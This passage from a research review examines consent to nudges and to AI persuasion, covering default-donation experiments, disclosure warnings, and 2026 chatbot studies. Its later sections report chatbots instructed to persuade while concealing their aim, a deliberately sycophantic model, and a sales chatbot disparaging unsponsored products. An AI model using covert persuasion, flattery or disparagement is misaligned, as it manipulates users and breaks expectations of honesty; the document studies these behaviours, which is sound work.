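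Even a unanimous poll can miss people who would refuse. If 3% of people would refuse, a random sample of 100 has a chance of $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%, of including none of them.

Wilson admits that no poll can rule out such cases. He suggests that subjects who would have refused should have the chance to withdraw their data. Clarke regards this as poor compensation, because the experiment has already violated their autonomy. The remedy is even less adequate for influence, because withdrawing data would not undo a year in which an app changed a user's habits.

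Polls are therefore more useful for ruling techniques out than for approving them. If 60% of users would refuse to let an assistant invent a person, the company has good reason not to try it on anyone who hasn't explicitly agreed. Even if only 2% would refuse, the company doesn't know who they are, but unlike a psychologist in a shopping centre, it can usually find out by asking each user.

### How the question changes the answer

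The wording of a question can affect the result as much as the technique it asks about. Meisel and Roth describe a study of lung cancer treatments in which people chose radiation less often when researchers named it than when they gave the same information but called it treatment "B". The word "radiation" evidently put some people off, and a word such as "manipulation" might do the same.

More detail doesn't necessarily solve this. Epstein and Lasagna gave people consent forms of different lengths for the same imaginary drug study. People who read longer forms were less willing to take part, but they understood the study less well. The shorter forms used more conversational language and played down the risks. We can't tell whether the longer forms made people less willing by informing them or by confusing them, or whether the shorter forms made people more willing by making the study sound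 safer than it was. A company that wanted a high approval rate could choose the short form and truthfully say that people understood it better.

In one study, clinics asked psychiatric patients to sign a form releasing information about them to a state mental health department. When staff just let patients read the form and sign it, nobody refused. When staff also said that patients would get the same services if they did not sign, 80% refused at one clinic and 59% at another. The investigator thought the difference between the clinics probably reflected the status of the person asking, since a clerk spoke to the patients at one and a professional at the other.

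All the patients who had signed in the first arrangement gave actual consent, but most in the second withheld it once they knew they would lose nothing by refusing. So a survey about AI influence needs to describe the technique and make clear whether people could refuse it and keep the rest of the service. A respondent who hears only that an assistant may "try to influence" its users could be thinking of a reminder to exercise or of the invented broker. Researchers could describe the broker to similar groups in two or more honest ways and ask each group whether they would allow him in their own conversations. If many more people agreed to one description than to another, the difference would show how much of the agreement depended on the wording.

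## Experiments that ask for consent before a real nudge

A survey about an invented broker can't show whether people who refused consent in advance would resist him, or how anyone would feel about him afterwards, because respondents never meet him. To learn that, researchers have to ask for consent and then use the technique. They have mostly done this with nudges, since a default on an online form is easy to change and unlikely to do much harm.

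### Asking permission and ignoring the answer

In 2024, researchers at King's College London reported an experiment in which they asked 1,518 UK citizens for consent to a nudge and then nudged all of them. Participants first answered questions about their politics, their trust in other people, their altruism and how much control they felt they had over their decisions. They then read a short explanation of nudges, with two defaults as examples: a British policy that makes people organ donors unless they opt out, and the way some charities sign people up for newsletters unless they decline. When asked whether they consented to being nudged towards a choice that would improve welfare, 1,081 participants (71%) said yes and 437 (29%) said no.

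This was general prior consent, because participants knew roughly what a nudge was but not which one they would get. The nudge was a default donation. Each participant could give up to £10 of extra winnings from the survey to one of more than 200 charities, and the form marked £2 as the default. Some saw only the £2 default and a way to enter another amount, while others saw a list of £1, £2, £5 and £10 with £2 marked. Afterwards the researchers told all participants that they had been nudged, either with their consent or despite their refusal, and gave them a chance to change the donation.

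| | Consented | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the default | 68% | 66% |
| Average donation | £4.50 | £4.10 |
| Wanted to change the donation after learning of the nudge | 6% | 7% |

The default therefore seems to have influenced people who refused it in advance about as much as people who agreed to it. We can't tell how much, if at all, it influenced either group, because every participant saw a default.

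The donations are also hard to interpret. If 68% of the consenting group had given exactly £2, the rest would have had to give about £9.80 each for the average to reach £4.50. The 68% may include people who picked £5 or £10 from the list, if they counted as not having opted out. The researchers judged the 40p gap between the groups not meaningful. It is small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation, but they had chosen a sample size to detect differences of about a sixth or more, so they could have missed a real difference of this size.

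The groups differed much more in how they felt. On scales from 0 to 10, refusers reported 1.3 points more resentment of the nudge than consenters, 0.85 points less support for it, and 1.55 points less happiness. They also regretted their donation slightly more, by 0.26 points, though this difference held up under only one of two statistical adjustments.

The researchers suggest that organisations ask for consent and leave refusers alone. This would probably bring in fewer donations than nudging everyone, and we can estimate the difference if the default works equally well on people who consent and people who refuse. Suppose the default raises the share of people who give £2 by 20 percentage points. A charity that honoured every refusal would nudge only 71% of people, so the overall rise would be about 14 points. That loss seems modest, but a charity short of money might be unwilling to accept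 it.

The 71% figure should not be applied to other techniques. The question mentioned improving welfare, and both examples were familiar and mild. The nudge also came from researchers, whom people may trust more than they trust a company or a government. In another set of online experiments, people objected less to such interventions from employers than from the government. Some refused the choice the government was promoting, although they would have made it without the intervention.

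### Why the refusers were less happy

The London researchers conclude that violating consent lowers welfare. This is plausible, but the people whose consent they violated had chosen to be in that group and may have differed from the others from the start.

Let $R$ be the average happiness of refusers and $C$ that of consenters. A subscript 1 marks people who were nudged and then told about it, and a subscript 0 marks the same people as they would have been if the researchers had left them alone. Then

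$$R_1 - C_1 = (R_0 - C_0) + [(R_1 - R_0) - (C_1 - C_0)].$$

The researchers measured the left-hand side, which was −1.55. The first term on the right is the gap that would have existed anyway. The part in square brackets is how much worse the nudge and the news about it were for refusers than for consenters. If refusers would have been a point less happy in any case, only 0.55 points of the gap are due to the experiment. The researchers couldn't separate the two terms because they nudged every refuser. They also measured happiness only at the end, so we don't know whether anyone's happiness fell.

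The groups seem to have differed beforehand. People who trusted others more were more likely to consent, and people on the political right were less likely to. Trust was also linked to lower resentment. A distrustful person might therefore refuse the nudge, resent it and report being unhappy, even if refusing did not change how the nudge affected her.

The researchers tried to address this by matching. They used people's answers at the start of the survey to estimate how likely each person was to refuse, then compared each refuser with a consenter who had a similar estimated likelihood. The differences between refusers and consenters grew after matching. If distrust alone had produced them, they should have shrunk among equally trusting pairs.

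Matching makes it less likely that politics, trust or anything else the survey recorded explains the result, but it can't account for traits that weren't measured. Two women might have the same politics, education and level of trust, but one hates being steered and refuses consent, while the other agrees. Matching treats them as equivalent, although they differ in the attitude that the consent question was meant to reveal. The researchers accept that unobserved differences may remain, and suggest surveying the same people repeatedly.

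Researchers can't randomly assign consent, but they could have nudged a randomly chosen half of the 437 people who refused and left the other half alone. Comparing the two halves would have shown the effect of overriding a refusal.

Asking the question may also have created some of the resentment. A person who comes across a £2 default on a charity's website may hardly notice it. If the charity first asks whether it may use one and she says no, using it anyway also disregards her answer. In Enoch's terms, the default may do little to alienate her from her commitments, but ignoring her refusal violates her sovereignty. The London researchers asked every participant, so they can't separate resentment of the default from resentment of being ignored.

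This might explain why refusers resented the nudge but mostly left their donations alone. The researchers similarly suggest that people may dislike an attempt to manipulate them even if it doesn't change what they do. They also suggest that the nudge may have worked, and that people may then have found it uncomfortable to take money back from a charity. So although 93% of refusers did not want to change their donation, this is weak evidence that they approved of how the researchers got it.

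### Honouring some of the refusals

In one small experiment, some people who refused the nudge did not receive it. Just and Gabrielyan (2025), in *On nudging and psychological reactance*, tested a nudge meant to make people eat fewer potato chips. Every fifth chip in the can was red, to help people notice how many they had eaten. Participants ate from the cans while watching a television comedy episode, and the researchers counted the chips that remained.

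In one condition, Just and Gabrielyan explained the purpose of the red chips and asked people whether they wanted a can with red chips in it. Of 71 people, 41 said yes. The other 30 picked a can from a group that secretly held equal numbers of both kinds, so chance decided whether they got the ordinary can they had asked for. They report that the 16 people who got ordinary cans ate an average of 12.3 chips, and the 14 who got cans with red chips ate 15.1.

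This apparent defiance could easily be chance, because people varied so much in how many chips they ate. With groups this small, the results are compatible with the unwanted nudge making people eat anything from about seven fewer chips to about thirteen more. The design is right for finding out what happens when somebody overrides a refusal, but it would need many more people to give an answer.

People who received red chips without an explanation ate an average of 8.1 chips, compared with 9.3 for people who received ordinary chips, a difference too small to show that the nudge worked. Surprisingly, when the researchers explained that red chips had led people to eat less, consumption rose to 15.6. Just and Gabrielyan interpret this as reactance, a rebellion against a perceived threat to one's freedom. Even the people who had asked for red chips ate 13.6.

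Reactance seems an unlikely reason for the behaviour of those 41 people, since they had chosen the nudge themselves. Just and Gabrielyan wonder whether the explanation participants received made them think about eating, or whether choosing the sensible can made them feel entitled to more chips. They also assigned whole sessions rather than individuals to each condition, so people may have copied how much their neighbours ate. In any case, consenting to a nudge doesn't guarantee that it will help.

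Other experiments suggest the same. Just and Gabrielyan mention a 2023 study in which people who wanted to buy green products chose a default that favoured those products, then overrode it. *Immediate backfire?* reports an experiment with 611 people in the UK, in which a nudge towards sustainable food backfired after people had pledged to choose such food. Agreeing to be influenced may sometimes satisfy people's wish to improve, and so reduce their efforts to improve.

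People do accept stronger measures when they want help. In a study that Just and Gabrielyan describe, grocery shoppers could promise to buy 5% more healthy food and agree to lose a 25% discount in any month they failed. Of the households offered this, 36% accepted. Their healthy purchases rose by an average of 3.5%, less than they had promised.

### A right to refuse

The London refusers' answers had no effect. In *Paternalistic interventions*, Bartling and Srinivasan (2025) compared answers that people know will count with answers that somebody may ignore.

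In the experiment, one participant, the chooser, picks between two cash bonuses. One bonus is easy to read and the other is obscured, so the chooser can easily pick the smaller one by mistake. A second participant knows both amounts and can step in. In some versions, the second participant can only tell the chooser which bonus is larger and let them choose again. In others, the second participant can overrule the chooser and pick the larger bonus.

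Before learning whether the other participant will intervene, the chooser says whether they want the intervention. Bartling and Srinivasan planned to vary whether a refusal is binding. Some choosers state a preference, which the other participant sees but may disregard. Others have a right to withhold consent, and if they do, their own choice stands.

Choosers preferred information to being overruled, and they wanted help more when they thought they were likely to make a mistake. They were also more willing to accept an intervention when they had the right to refuse it. This is encouraging for the prior-consent test, because one might expect people to use such a right mainly to say no. Bartling and Srinivasan suggest that an intervention burdens the person who receives it, especially when it infringes on their autonomy. A right to refuse could reduce that burden even for people who say yes,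 since the intervention then happens only because they allowed it.

The wording could account for some of the increase, though. Choosers without the right said whether they *preferred* an intervention, while those with the right said whether they *consented* to it. People can consent to something they don't prefer, as when a passenger lets a stranger take the next seat. Researchers could isolate the effect of the right by asking both groups whether they wanted the intervention and varying only whether a refusal was binding.

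The larger bonus was also better for nearly everyone, so the person who stepped in had little room to impose their own values. If people could refuse a nudge towards charity, more of them might do so, because they may disagree about where the money should go.

### Expecting to lose control

When people decide whether to consent to a nudge, they may be guessing how it will feel. Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, compared such guesses with reports from people who had experienced the nudge. In all three studies, participants in a five-minute survey could choose to spend another five minutes on a longer version for no extra pay. In the nudge condition, the longer version was selected by default.

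In one study, 451 people only imagined the request. They read an explanation of how the question worked and rated how autonomous they would have felt on a scale from 1 to 5. People who imagined the default expected slightly less autonomy than those who imagined a neutral question (3.80 against 3.96), but the difference could have been due to chance. The default group did expect to be less satisfied with their choice.

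Another 454 people had to make the choice for real and received no explanation. The default raised acceptance of the longer version to 61%, compared with 45% among those given a neutral question. Yet the people it had influenced reported as much autonomy and satisfaction as everyone else.

The last study, with 1,322 people, combined the two approaches and varied whether people received an explanation. Those who imagined the request gave these average ratings:

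| Imagined request | Expected autonomy | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.90 | 4.08 |
| Default without an explanation | 3.78 | 4.00 |
| Default with an explanation | 3.69 | 3.92 |

Only the explained default differed reliably from the neutral question. The differences were small, at 0.31 standard deviations for autonomy and 0.29 for satisfaction. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would expect more autonomy than a randomly chosen person from the explained group about 59% of the time. People who actually faced the default reported no loss of autonomy or satisfaction, with or without an explanation.

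These studies lack the case most relevant to informed consent, a default that the researchers explained and that also worked. In the last study, the default did not reliably change what people chose. People accepted the longer version 49.5% of the time with an unexplained default and 49.3% with an explained one, compared with 43.4% with the neutral question. Among people who remembered how the form had presented the question, the unexplained default did work, but the explained one did not.

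Wachner and colleagues also chose not to compare the imagined and real conditions directly, because people may take a hypothetical question less seriously or think about it in more moral terms. They found a drop in one set of conditions and no drop in the other. This result doesn't measure how wrong any individual's forecast was, since no one made a forecast and then went through the nudge.

Wachner and colleagues think people are bad at predicting their feelings. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how much events will affect their emotions and overlook how well they cope with bad ones. Someone who reads about a default may expect to feel manipulated, when in practice she will tick a box and forget about it. Explaining the default could strengthen that expectation by drawing attention to it. In the first study, the explanation told people that they are usually unaware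 of such nudges.

If so, some people who refuse in advance do so because of a factual mistake. The informed counterfactual requires people to know how a technique tends to affect those who experience it, which would include knowing that most feel no less in control. Someone who had refused only because she expected to feel pushed around might then agree.

But people may object to something the ratings don't capture. One item on the scale asked whether people felt that their choice was an expression of themselves. A person can agree because she doesn't know what influenced her, or because she knows and still thinks of the choice as hers. If a landlord secretly reads a tenant's letters, her sense of privacy doesn't change. But if she had told him beforehand that he may not read them, her refusal was not a wrong prediction of how she would feel.

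The London experiment partly supports this objection, since refusers reported more resentment after they had experienced the nudge and knew about it. If they had only been wrong to expect an unpleasant experience, an uneventful one should have reassured them. However, refusers may be more resentful in general, so this evidence has the same weakness as before.

Researchers could test the two explanations by telling people that those given a default felt as autonomous as those who were not, and then asking for consent again. People who had refused because they expected to feel less autonomous should tend to change their answers, while people who object to others steering their choices would have no reason to change theirs.

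### Noticing an influence without minding it

A different team looked for a loss of autonomy in three experiments with 2,083 people and measured more than one kind of reaction. In the first two, participants imagined furnishing a flat with ten appliances, each available in a standard version and a greener, more expensive one. Some had to opt out of the green versions, some had to opt in, and some had to choose a version of each appliance. In the third experiment, participants decided whether to keep a 20-cent bonus or give it to hurricane relief.

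The defaults had large effects. In the first experiment, people chose an average of 6.75 green appliances when they had to opt out and 3.38 when they had to opt in. In the third, 44.4% gave away the bonus when that was the default, 35.5% when they had to make an active choice, and 25.9% when keeping the money was the default. But people there felt equally autonomous whether donating was the default or they had to choose, with an average of 7.92 out of 9 in both groups.

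Finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none, so the team combined the experiments to test how large a loss of felt autonomy they could rule out. They could exclude a loss of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation from using a default instead of an active choice, but a smaller loss or a slight gain remained possible.

The team also filled part of the gap that Wachner and colleagues had left. In the second appliance experiment, they told half the participants how the form was likely to affect their choices. Among those who understood this, the opt-out default still led people to choose many more green appliances, and they felt no less autonomous. But the appliances were imaginary, and when real money was at stake, the default had no reliable effect among people who had understood the disclosure. Of these, 42.6% gave the bonus away under the donation default, compared with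 41.9% when they had to choose.

In the bonus experiment, the donation default did not change how autonomous participants felt, but it did raise their ratings of how far the form seemed to threaten their freedom by trying to influence them. These ratings averaged 2.95 out of 9 with the default and 2.55 when participants had to choose. So some people noticed the attempt to influence them and still felt that the choice was their own. Participants also objected little to the format, with average ratings of 2.64 for the default and 2.47 when they had to choose, though sympathy for hurricane victims may have kept these ratings low.

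This counts against the idea that people who feel autonomous must have missed the influence, and it shows that felt autonomy can't be the only measure of whether a technique is acceptable. The team raises the possibility of an "autonomy bias", in which people believe their actions are their own unless they have strong evidence to the contrary. They consider the reply that people who judge themselves to be fine are fine, but accepting it would make it hard to object to any influence that people don't detect.

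The team also did not ask its participants for consent. Their ratings showed no sign of a separate group who disliked the default, but some of them might have refused if asked, and might then have minded a default they otherwise accepted.

### Defaults that survive a warning

Some critics argued that nudges work only if people don't know about them, in which case asking for informed consent would stop them from working. In 2015, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning* with alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*, whose average age was about 50. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive for end-of-life care.

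For five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes, the form came with an answer already selected, either prolonging life or avoiding discomfort. Some participants learned about the defaults before they began and others only after they finished. The researchers also told them other people had received the opposite defaults, so that nobody would mistake the selected answer for medical advice. Everyone then filled in a second form that had no defaults.

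| | Chose comfort after a comfort default | Chose comfort after a default of prolonging life | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the effect survived, and they suggest that policymakers can disclose defaults without weakening them much. But the warning seems to have removed about two fifths of the effect, and among people who received it, the default reliably changed the answer on only one of the five individual treatments. The last row is more troubling for consent, because these people knew that a randomly chosen default had influenced them, yet their answers on a fresh form still reflected it. They may have been unwilling to rethink the question or may have wanted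 to seem consistent, but the default may also have changed how they thought about the treatments.

The default had no clear effect on participants' overall goal. More than three quarters chose comfort whichever form they received. People seem harder to influence when they already have a firm view, as Sunstein's account of people without settled preferences would suggest.

Later experiments have mostly found that disclosure does little to weaken a nudge. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews several dozen and describes only a few exceptions. In one, telling people about a default reduced the share who donated part of a bonus from 62% to 50%. In some others, a message about the default made people more likely to follow it. The message may itself be persuasive, so Michaelsen calls the combination of default and message a "double nudge".

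Michaelsen is cautious about the overall result because many participants don't take in the disclosure. In several experiments, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In the bonus experiment with hurricane relief, 47% of those who received the disclosure failed such a question. In another experiment, 71% of the students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out. People who received a disclosure may have behaved like those who did not because the two groups knew nearly the same amount.

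Even if a savings app describes its defaults accurately and asks users to agree to them, many may agree without understanding what they read. A question that checks their understanding would help, as long as the app didn't treat a wrong answer as consent.

The timing of disclosure also seems to matter. Michaelsen reports two experiments in which people thought worse of whoever had set a nudge when they learned about it afterwards. Other experiments found no such effect when people learned about it in advance. Most of this research took place online or in laboratories. *Defaults at Work*, a field experiment on standing desks, notes that earlier researchers had not tested disclosure in a real workplace.

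Telling people about a default is different from asking for their consent to it. Loewenstein's participants could reject the answer that the form had selected, but they couldn't ask for a form without a preselected answer. Defaults can also influence whether people give consent when asked. An advance directive is a way of giving consent beforehand, and Loewenstein and colleagues cite an earlier study in which defaults had a major effect on the real directives of seriously ill patients. Similarly, an app could ask its users whether it may nudge them and have "yes" already selected. Many would leave it selected, and the company would have a record of prior consent that its own nudge had helped to produce. The question about consent should therefore have no default, so that users have to choose an answer themselves.

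## Experiments that tell people about AI persuasion before it happens

Most defaults work about as well once people know about them, so someone who agrees to a default after an honest description gets roughly what they agreed to. But telling people about a persuasive chatbot beforehand can weaken its effect. In one 2026 experiment, a chatbot moved people's opinions only half as far when they had read its instructions before the conversation.

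This creates a problem for the prior-consent test because informed consent requires disclosure. If disclosure weakens a technique, people who consent have agreed to the weaker version. Suppose the man with the savings reads that an assistant will try to talk him out of his plan, and he lets it try. If the assistant starts at once, he will be on his guard, and he gets what he agreed to. If the company waits until he has forgotten the notice, the same arguments may affect him much more. His consent covers that only if he knew the delay would make the arguments more effective. A company that never discloses the technique also can't defend itself by citing people who accepted it after disclosure, because they accepted a weaker version.

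### Which disclosures weaken persuasion

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. Each person rated the policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages, and rated the policy again. The chatbot argued for the policy with facts and evidence and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone.

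About a third of the participants saw no disclosure. Another third saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both saying that they were talking to an AI. The rest saw a longer card that also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and said that it would not admit its aim during the conversation. Participants had to wait ten seconds before they could click past either card.

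Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a vaguer warning on 3,208 Americans. People read that language models can sound confident while being inaccurate or one-sided, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning did not mention what the model in the experiment would do. In one study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some of them also read which side the model was instructed to argue for.

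Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied flattery instead of argument. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. AI researchers call this sycophancy. Some participants saw no label, and others saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI. A stronger banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

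| What people read | Influence | Opinions of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr: AI label | opinions moved 13.1 points, against 12.6 with no label | no clear change |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr: AI label, aim and instructions | opinions moved 6.3 points | colder by 5 points out of 100, and more manipulative by 0.6 on a 7-point scale, than with the label alone |
| Orchinik and Rand: general warning | 46% less change across both studies | no clear change in trust in AI |
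| Orchinik and Rand: general warning and the model's side | 3.5 points less change, against 3.2 for the general warning in the same study | no clear change in trust in AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: AI label | no clear change | no clear change |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: sycophancy warnings | no clear change | less trusted and less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations |

Telling people only that they were talking to an AI made no detectable difference in either experiment that tried it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ruled out an effect on persuasion of more than about two points. They suggest that people already knew without the label, since 98% of those who saw no label also said they had talked to an AI chatbot.

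*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written political messages, and only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written them. The label changed people's beliefs about the author, but it did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded them. People seem to care more about an argument's purpose than about whether a machine produced it. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Someone who continues after that notice has agreed to talk to a machine, but not to let it change their mind.

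Disclosing the purpose seems to make people argue back. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 15.5% of the people who had read the chatbot's instructions openly disagreed with it at least once, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no disclosure. They also wrote slightly more messages, so giving up on the conversation does not explain why the chatbot persuaded them less. About a fifth of them could not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who took it in, compared with 6.7 points among everyone who saw the longer card.

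It's less clear whether a warning has to name the model's motive. Orchinik and Rand found that warnings reduced the change by almost the same amount with and without this detail, but their comparison was too imprecise to rule out a difference of about three points in either direction. The general warning's whole effect was only about that size.

A warning can also make people discount good arguments. Someone listening to Briggs's eloquent magician should lower their confidence by exactly as much as his eloquence raised it beyond what the evidence supports. We can't tell from either experiment whether participants adjusted by the right amount. If an assistant shows the man with the savings accurate and representative figures, and a warning leads him to dismiss half of them, he ends up less well informed. Orchinik and Rand therefore want future warnings to make people more discerning rather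 than more sceptical of everything.

### Why flattery may be harder to discount

The results on sycophancy are weaker than the title of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper implies. They decided in advance that the smallest effect that mattered was 0.15 standard deviations. The data are compatible with the two sycophancy warnings reducing people's belief that they were in the right by up to 0.19 and 0.20 standard deviations, so a worthwhile effect remains possible. The researchers could rule out a worthwhile improvement in willingness to repair the conflict from the stronger warning, but not from the milder one.

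Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so we also don't know how much influence a warning could have removed. Suppose flattery made people 0.3 standard deviations surer that they were right. A warning that halved this would have an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, which the experiment could easily have missed. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that warnings halve political persuasion.

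The political experiments were also better able to detect a small effect, because they measured attitudes before and after the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people whether they were in the right only after the conversation, so existing differences between people could hide the warning's effect.

If flattery really does remain more effective after a warning than political persuasion does, the way the warnings were presented may be part of the reason. A banner is easy to ignore while typing about a quarrel with a friend, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a page before the chat began. Vague wording is a less likely reason, since the general warning about political persuasion was vague too. A more interesting possibility is that flattery gives people less to argue with. A person can dispute a chatbot's claims about tax policy, but a chatbot that calls her behaviour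 understandable is telling her what she would like to believe. Ibrahim and colleagues report that their warnings did not make people feel any less understood or cared for by the chatbot.

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational person. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot and a user who weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires. In each round, the chatbot has two facts to choose from, and each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5. An impartial chatbot reports one at random. A sycophantic chatbot that never lies picks a fact that supports what the user has just said, if there is one.

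Imagine a woman who thinks it equally likely that she was right or wrong in a quarrel, and who tells the chatbot that she was right. If she was in fact wrong, an impartial chatbot gives her a supporting fact 40% of the time. The truthful sycophant does so whenever at least one of the two facts supports her, which has probability

$$1 - (3/5)^2 = 0.64.$$

If she was right, the corresponding figure is $1 - (2/5)^2 = 0.84$. So if she knows how the chatbot chooses, a supporting fact should raise her confidence to

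$$\frac{0.84}{0.84 + 0.64} \approx 57\%,$$

compared with 60% if the chatbot were impartial. Knowing about the flattery lets her discount each supportive message a little, but she still can't see what the chatbot left out. Over a long conversation, she may become almost certain of something false. In the simulations, this happened less often to users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but knowing did not fully protect them.

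### Disclosures that leave out the technique

A disclosure can be accurate and still leave out what persuades people most. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot. They randomly selected a fifth of the books to treat as sponsored. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when it had instructions to persuade people to choose them.

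Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw "Sponsored" labels on those books. Of this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The difference from the unwarned group could be chance, and the warned group took part about two weeks later, so other things may have changed. But if the warning had halved the effect of the persuasion, the figure would have been about 44%, well outside the margin of error.

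The labels marked the sponsored books, but much of the persuasion seems to have been about the unsponsored ones. The chatbot raised doubts about them and described them flatly, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book when it did this more. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics experimentally, so they can't be sure that the tactics caused the choices. Still, a customer who agrees to see sponsored recommendations has not agreed to let the chatbot disparage the alternatives.

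Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's longer card also left out how accurate the chatbot's claims were likely to be. It described the chatbot as using facts, evidence, data and expert opinions. In an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, prompting GPT-4o to argue this way made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. A newer model may do better. But someone who agrees to hear facts might well refuse if they knew that more than a third of them could be wrong.

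People may also know that a system uses a technique without being able to tell when. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before they knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive, on a 7-point scale, when it had the data. After the researchers told them, the difference fell to 0.33 points. There was no clear sign that the data's effect on their opinions shrank too. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings, and a sample of 24 people is too small to be conclusive.

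*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) similarly reports that participants noticed an AI using personal context in its arguments, yet their rankings of the options moved towards its view. The paper recommends letting people inspect and remove personal information before a system uses it in an argument. This is closer to asking for consent than a notice is, because it lets people refuse.

### Ratings before and after exposure

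Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people how acceptable the campaign's methods were, but only after the conversation. Those who had read the chatbot's instructions rated the methods 0.34 points lower on a 7-point scale than those who had seen only the AI label. They also supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

The same researchers had collected ratings in advance from other people. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to think of an issue that mattered to them, then read about outreach from a campaign that disagreed with them. The descriptions varied in whether a human or a chatbot would contact people and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. None of the participants received the outreach.

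Compared with information, persuasion lowered acceptability ratings by 0.50 points in the United States and 0.57 in the UK. Using a chatbot instead of a human lowered them by 0.58 and 0.55 points, respectively, but did not make people detectably less willing to take part. So these ratings, like approval of a nudge policy, can't substitute for consent.

The two experiments are hard to compare because they put different people in different situations. Among British participants, the advance ratings work out at about 3.1 out of 7 for a persuasive chatbot. After an actual conversation with full disclosure, the average was about 4.5. People may find such a chatbot less objectionable once they have talked to it, just as people who imagined a default expected to mind it more than those who faced one did. However, the first group imagined an opponent on an issue they cared about, while the second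 discussed a policy chosen at random. The chatbot may also have persuaded some of the second group before they rated its methods.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask people whether they accept a specific technique, expose them to it, ask them again, and compare each person's answers. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that did this with AI persuasion. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked 530 people to rate six ways of personalising an AI model, three of which the study had used. But it asked them only afterwards, and about personalisation rather than persuasion.

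Salvi and colleagues came closest to following individuals. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and let them choose again. In the groups that had faced active persuasion, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points from about a third, equivalent to roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. The drop was just as large among people who had received the warning, which suggests that the warning did not cover everything that mattered to them.

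Those people had also given a form of general prior consent. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had told the survey platform they were willing to take part in studies involving deception. Some of them still valued their choice less once they learned what this particular deception was.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's records also contain a rough measure of actual consent. Of the roughly 500 people who saw the chatbot's instructions, about ten left before the chat began, compared with five of those who saw only the AI label. So nearly everyone who saw the instructions was willing to talk to a chatbot they knew would try to change their opinion. But they had signed up for a paid survey, and leaving may have meant losing the money. A fairer test would let people decline the conversation and do something else for the same payment.

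### Willing to disclose and willing to accept

Under AI developers' published guidance, a model should not influence people in ways it would be unwilling to disclose, a rule related to the prior-consent test. Developers use such guidance in training, so it can affect what models do. Anthropic, for instance, uses *Claude's Constitution* directly in training its models, though it acknowledges that their behaviour may not always match the document.

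The rule would exclude the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which had instructions to hide its aim. It would also exclude a version of the bookselling chatbot that Salvi and colleagues told to conceal its persuasion. That version was less effective, but 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, and few could identify which books it had promoted. The researchers tested five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences in how many people each persuaded.

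The disclosure rule depends on what the persuader is willing to reveal, whereas the prior-consent test depends on what the person being persuaded would accept. An assistant could be willing to tell the actuary that it is about to use a moving story to change her mind about her savings, and she would still refuse to hear the story. The disclosure rule excludes techniques that depend on secrecy, but it allows unwanted techniques that work even when disclosed.

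A person can also consent to a technique that the assistant must be unwilling to disclose at the time. For example, a man who is afraid of doctors might ask an assistant to get him to a check-up by any harmless trick, and not to reveal the trick until afterwards. The assistant can do as he asks if the rule allows disclosure afterwards, or in general terms beforehand, but not if the rule requires it to be open throughout, even though he has consented.

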